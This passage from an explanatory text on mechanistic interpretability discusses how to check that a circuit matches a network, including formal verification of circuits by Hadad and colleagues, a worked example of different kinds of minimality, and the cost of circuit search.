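Passing such a test shows only that the search did better than chance. Both of Chen and colleagues' low-overlap circuits would almost certainly pass, and so would Drori's circuit for the nonsense task. A stricter control is to run the same search on a nonsense task or, as Lepori and colleagues did, on an untrained network.

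### Proving that a circuit matches the network

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit could still fail on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software, which can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a range. They joined a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the software to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount.

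Hadad and colleagues tested their provable search on small networks that classify images, with a range that covered every slight change to an image's pixels. For handwritten digits, circuits from an ordinary search stayed close enough to the network across the whole range in only 19.2% of cases. Circuits from the provable search always did, and they were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13. But each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. The researchers could also prove that a circuit stays faithful when the activations outside it vary over a range, so they didn't have to choose between setting those activations to zero and setting them to their averages.

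They also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In their example, a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

| Part | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output always equals $x_2$. A, B and C together also give this output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal. But removing B and C together leaves A, which gives the same output alone and is the smallest possible circuit. A search that removes one part at a time could stop at A, B and C and miss this smaller circuit.

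The smallest circuit isn't a complete description either, because it leaves out B. Removing B from the full network changes the network's answers, since nothing then cancels C. An ablation test would therefore find B necessary.

Stronger guarantees take more checks. One guarantee, weaker than local minimality, is that at least one part of the circuit is essential. Hadad and colleagues credit it to Adolfi and colleagues (2025), who studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery. For a network with 1,000 parts, a search that repeatedly halves the possibilities can find such a circuit in about 10 checks, while finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a million. Trying every circuit to find the smallest is infeasible for a network of this size.

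The search is easier if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass through the parts then gives a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful. The example doesn't have this property, since A alone is faithful but A and B together aren't. Language models often lack it too, because some of their components make the right answer less likely. Hadad and colleagues proved that the property holds under certain conditions if a circuit has to be faithful over a range of both inputs and activations outside the circuit.

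Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even then. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts where every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group. They then choose the fewest parts that include at least one from every group. This covering problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, though software can often solve it in practice. In their experiments, groups of up to three parts gave a lower limit on the circuit's size, and some circuits matched that limit.

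Each check is a proof about the network, and current verification software can't handle the largest models, so for now these guarantees apply only to small networks and to inputs close to chosen examples. They don't show whether any circuit in a language model is right, but ordinary searches score low on these small networks, which suggests that a circuit that works on a sample of inputs can fail on others.
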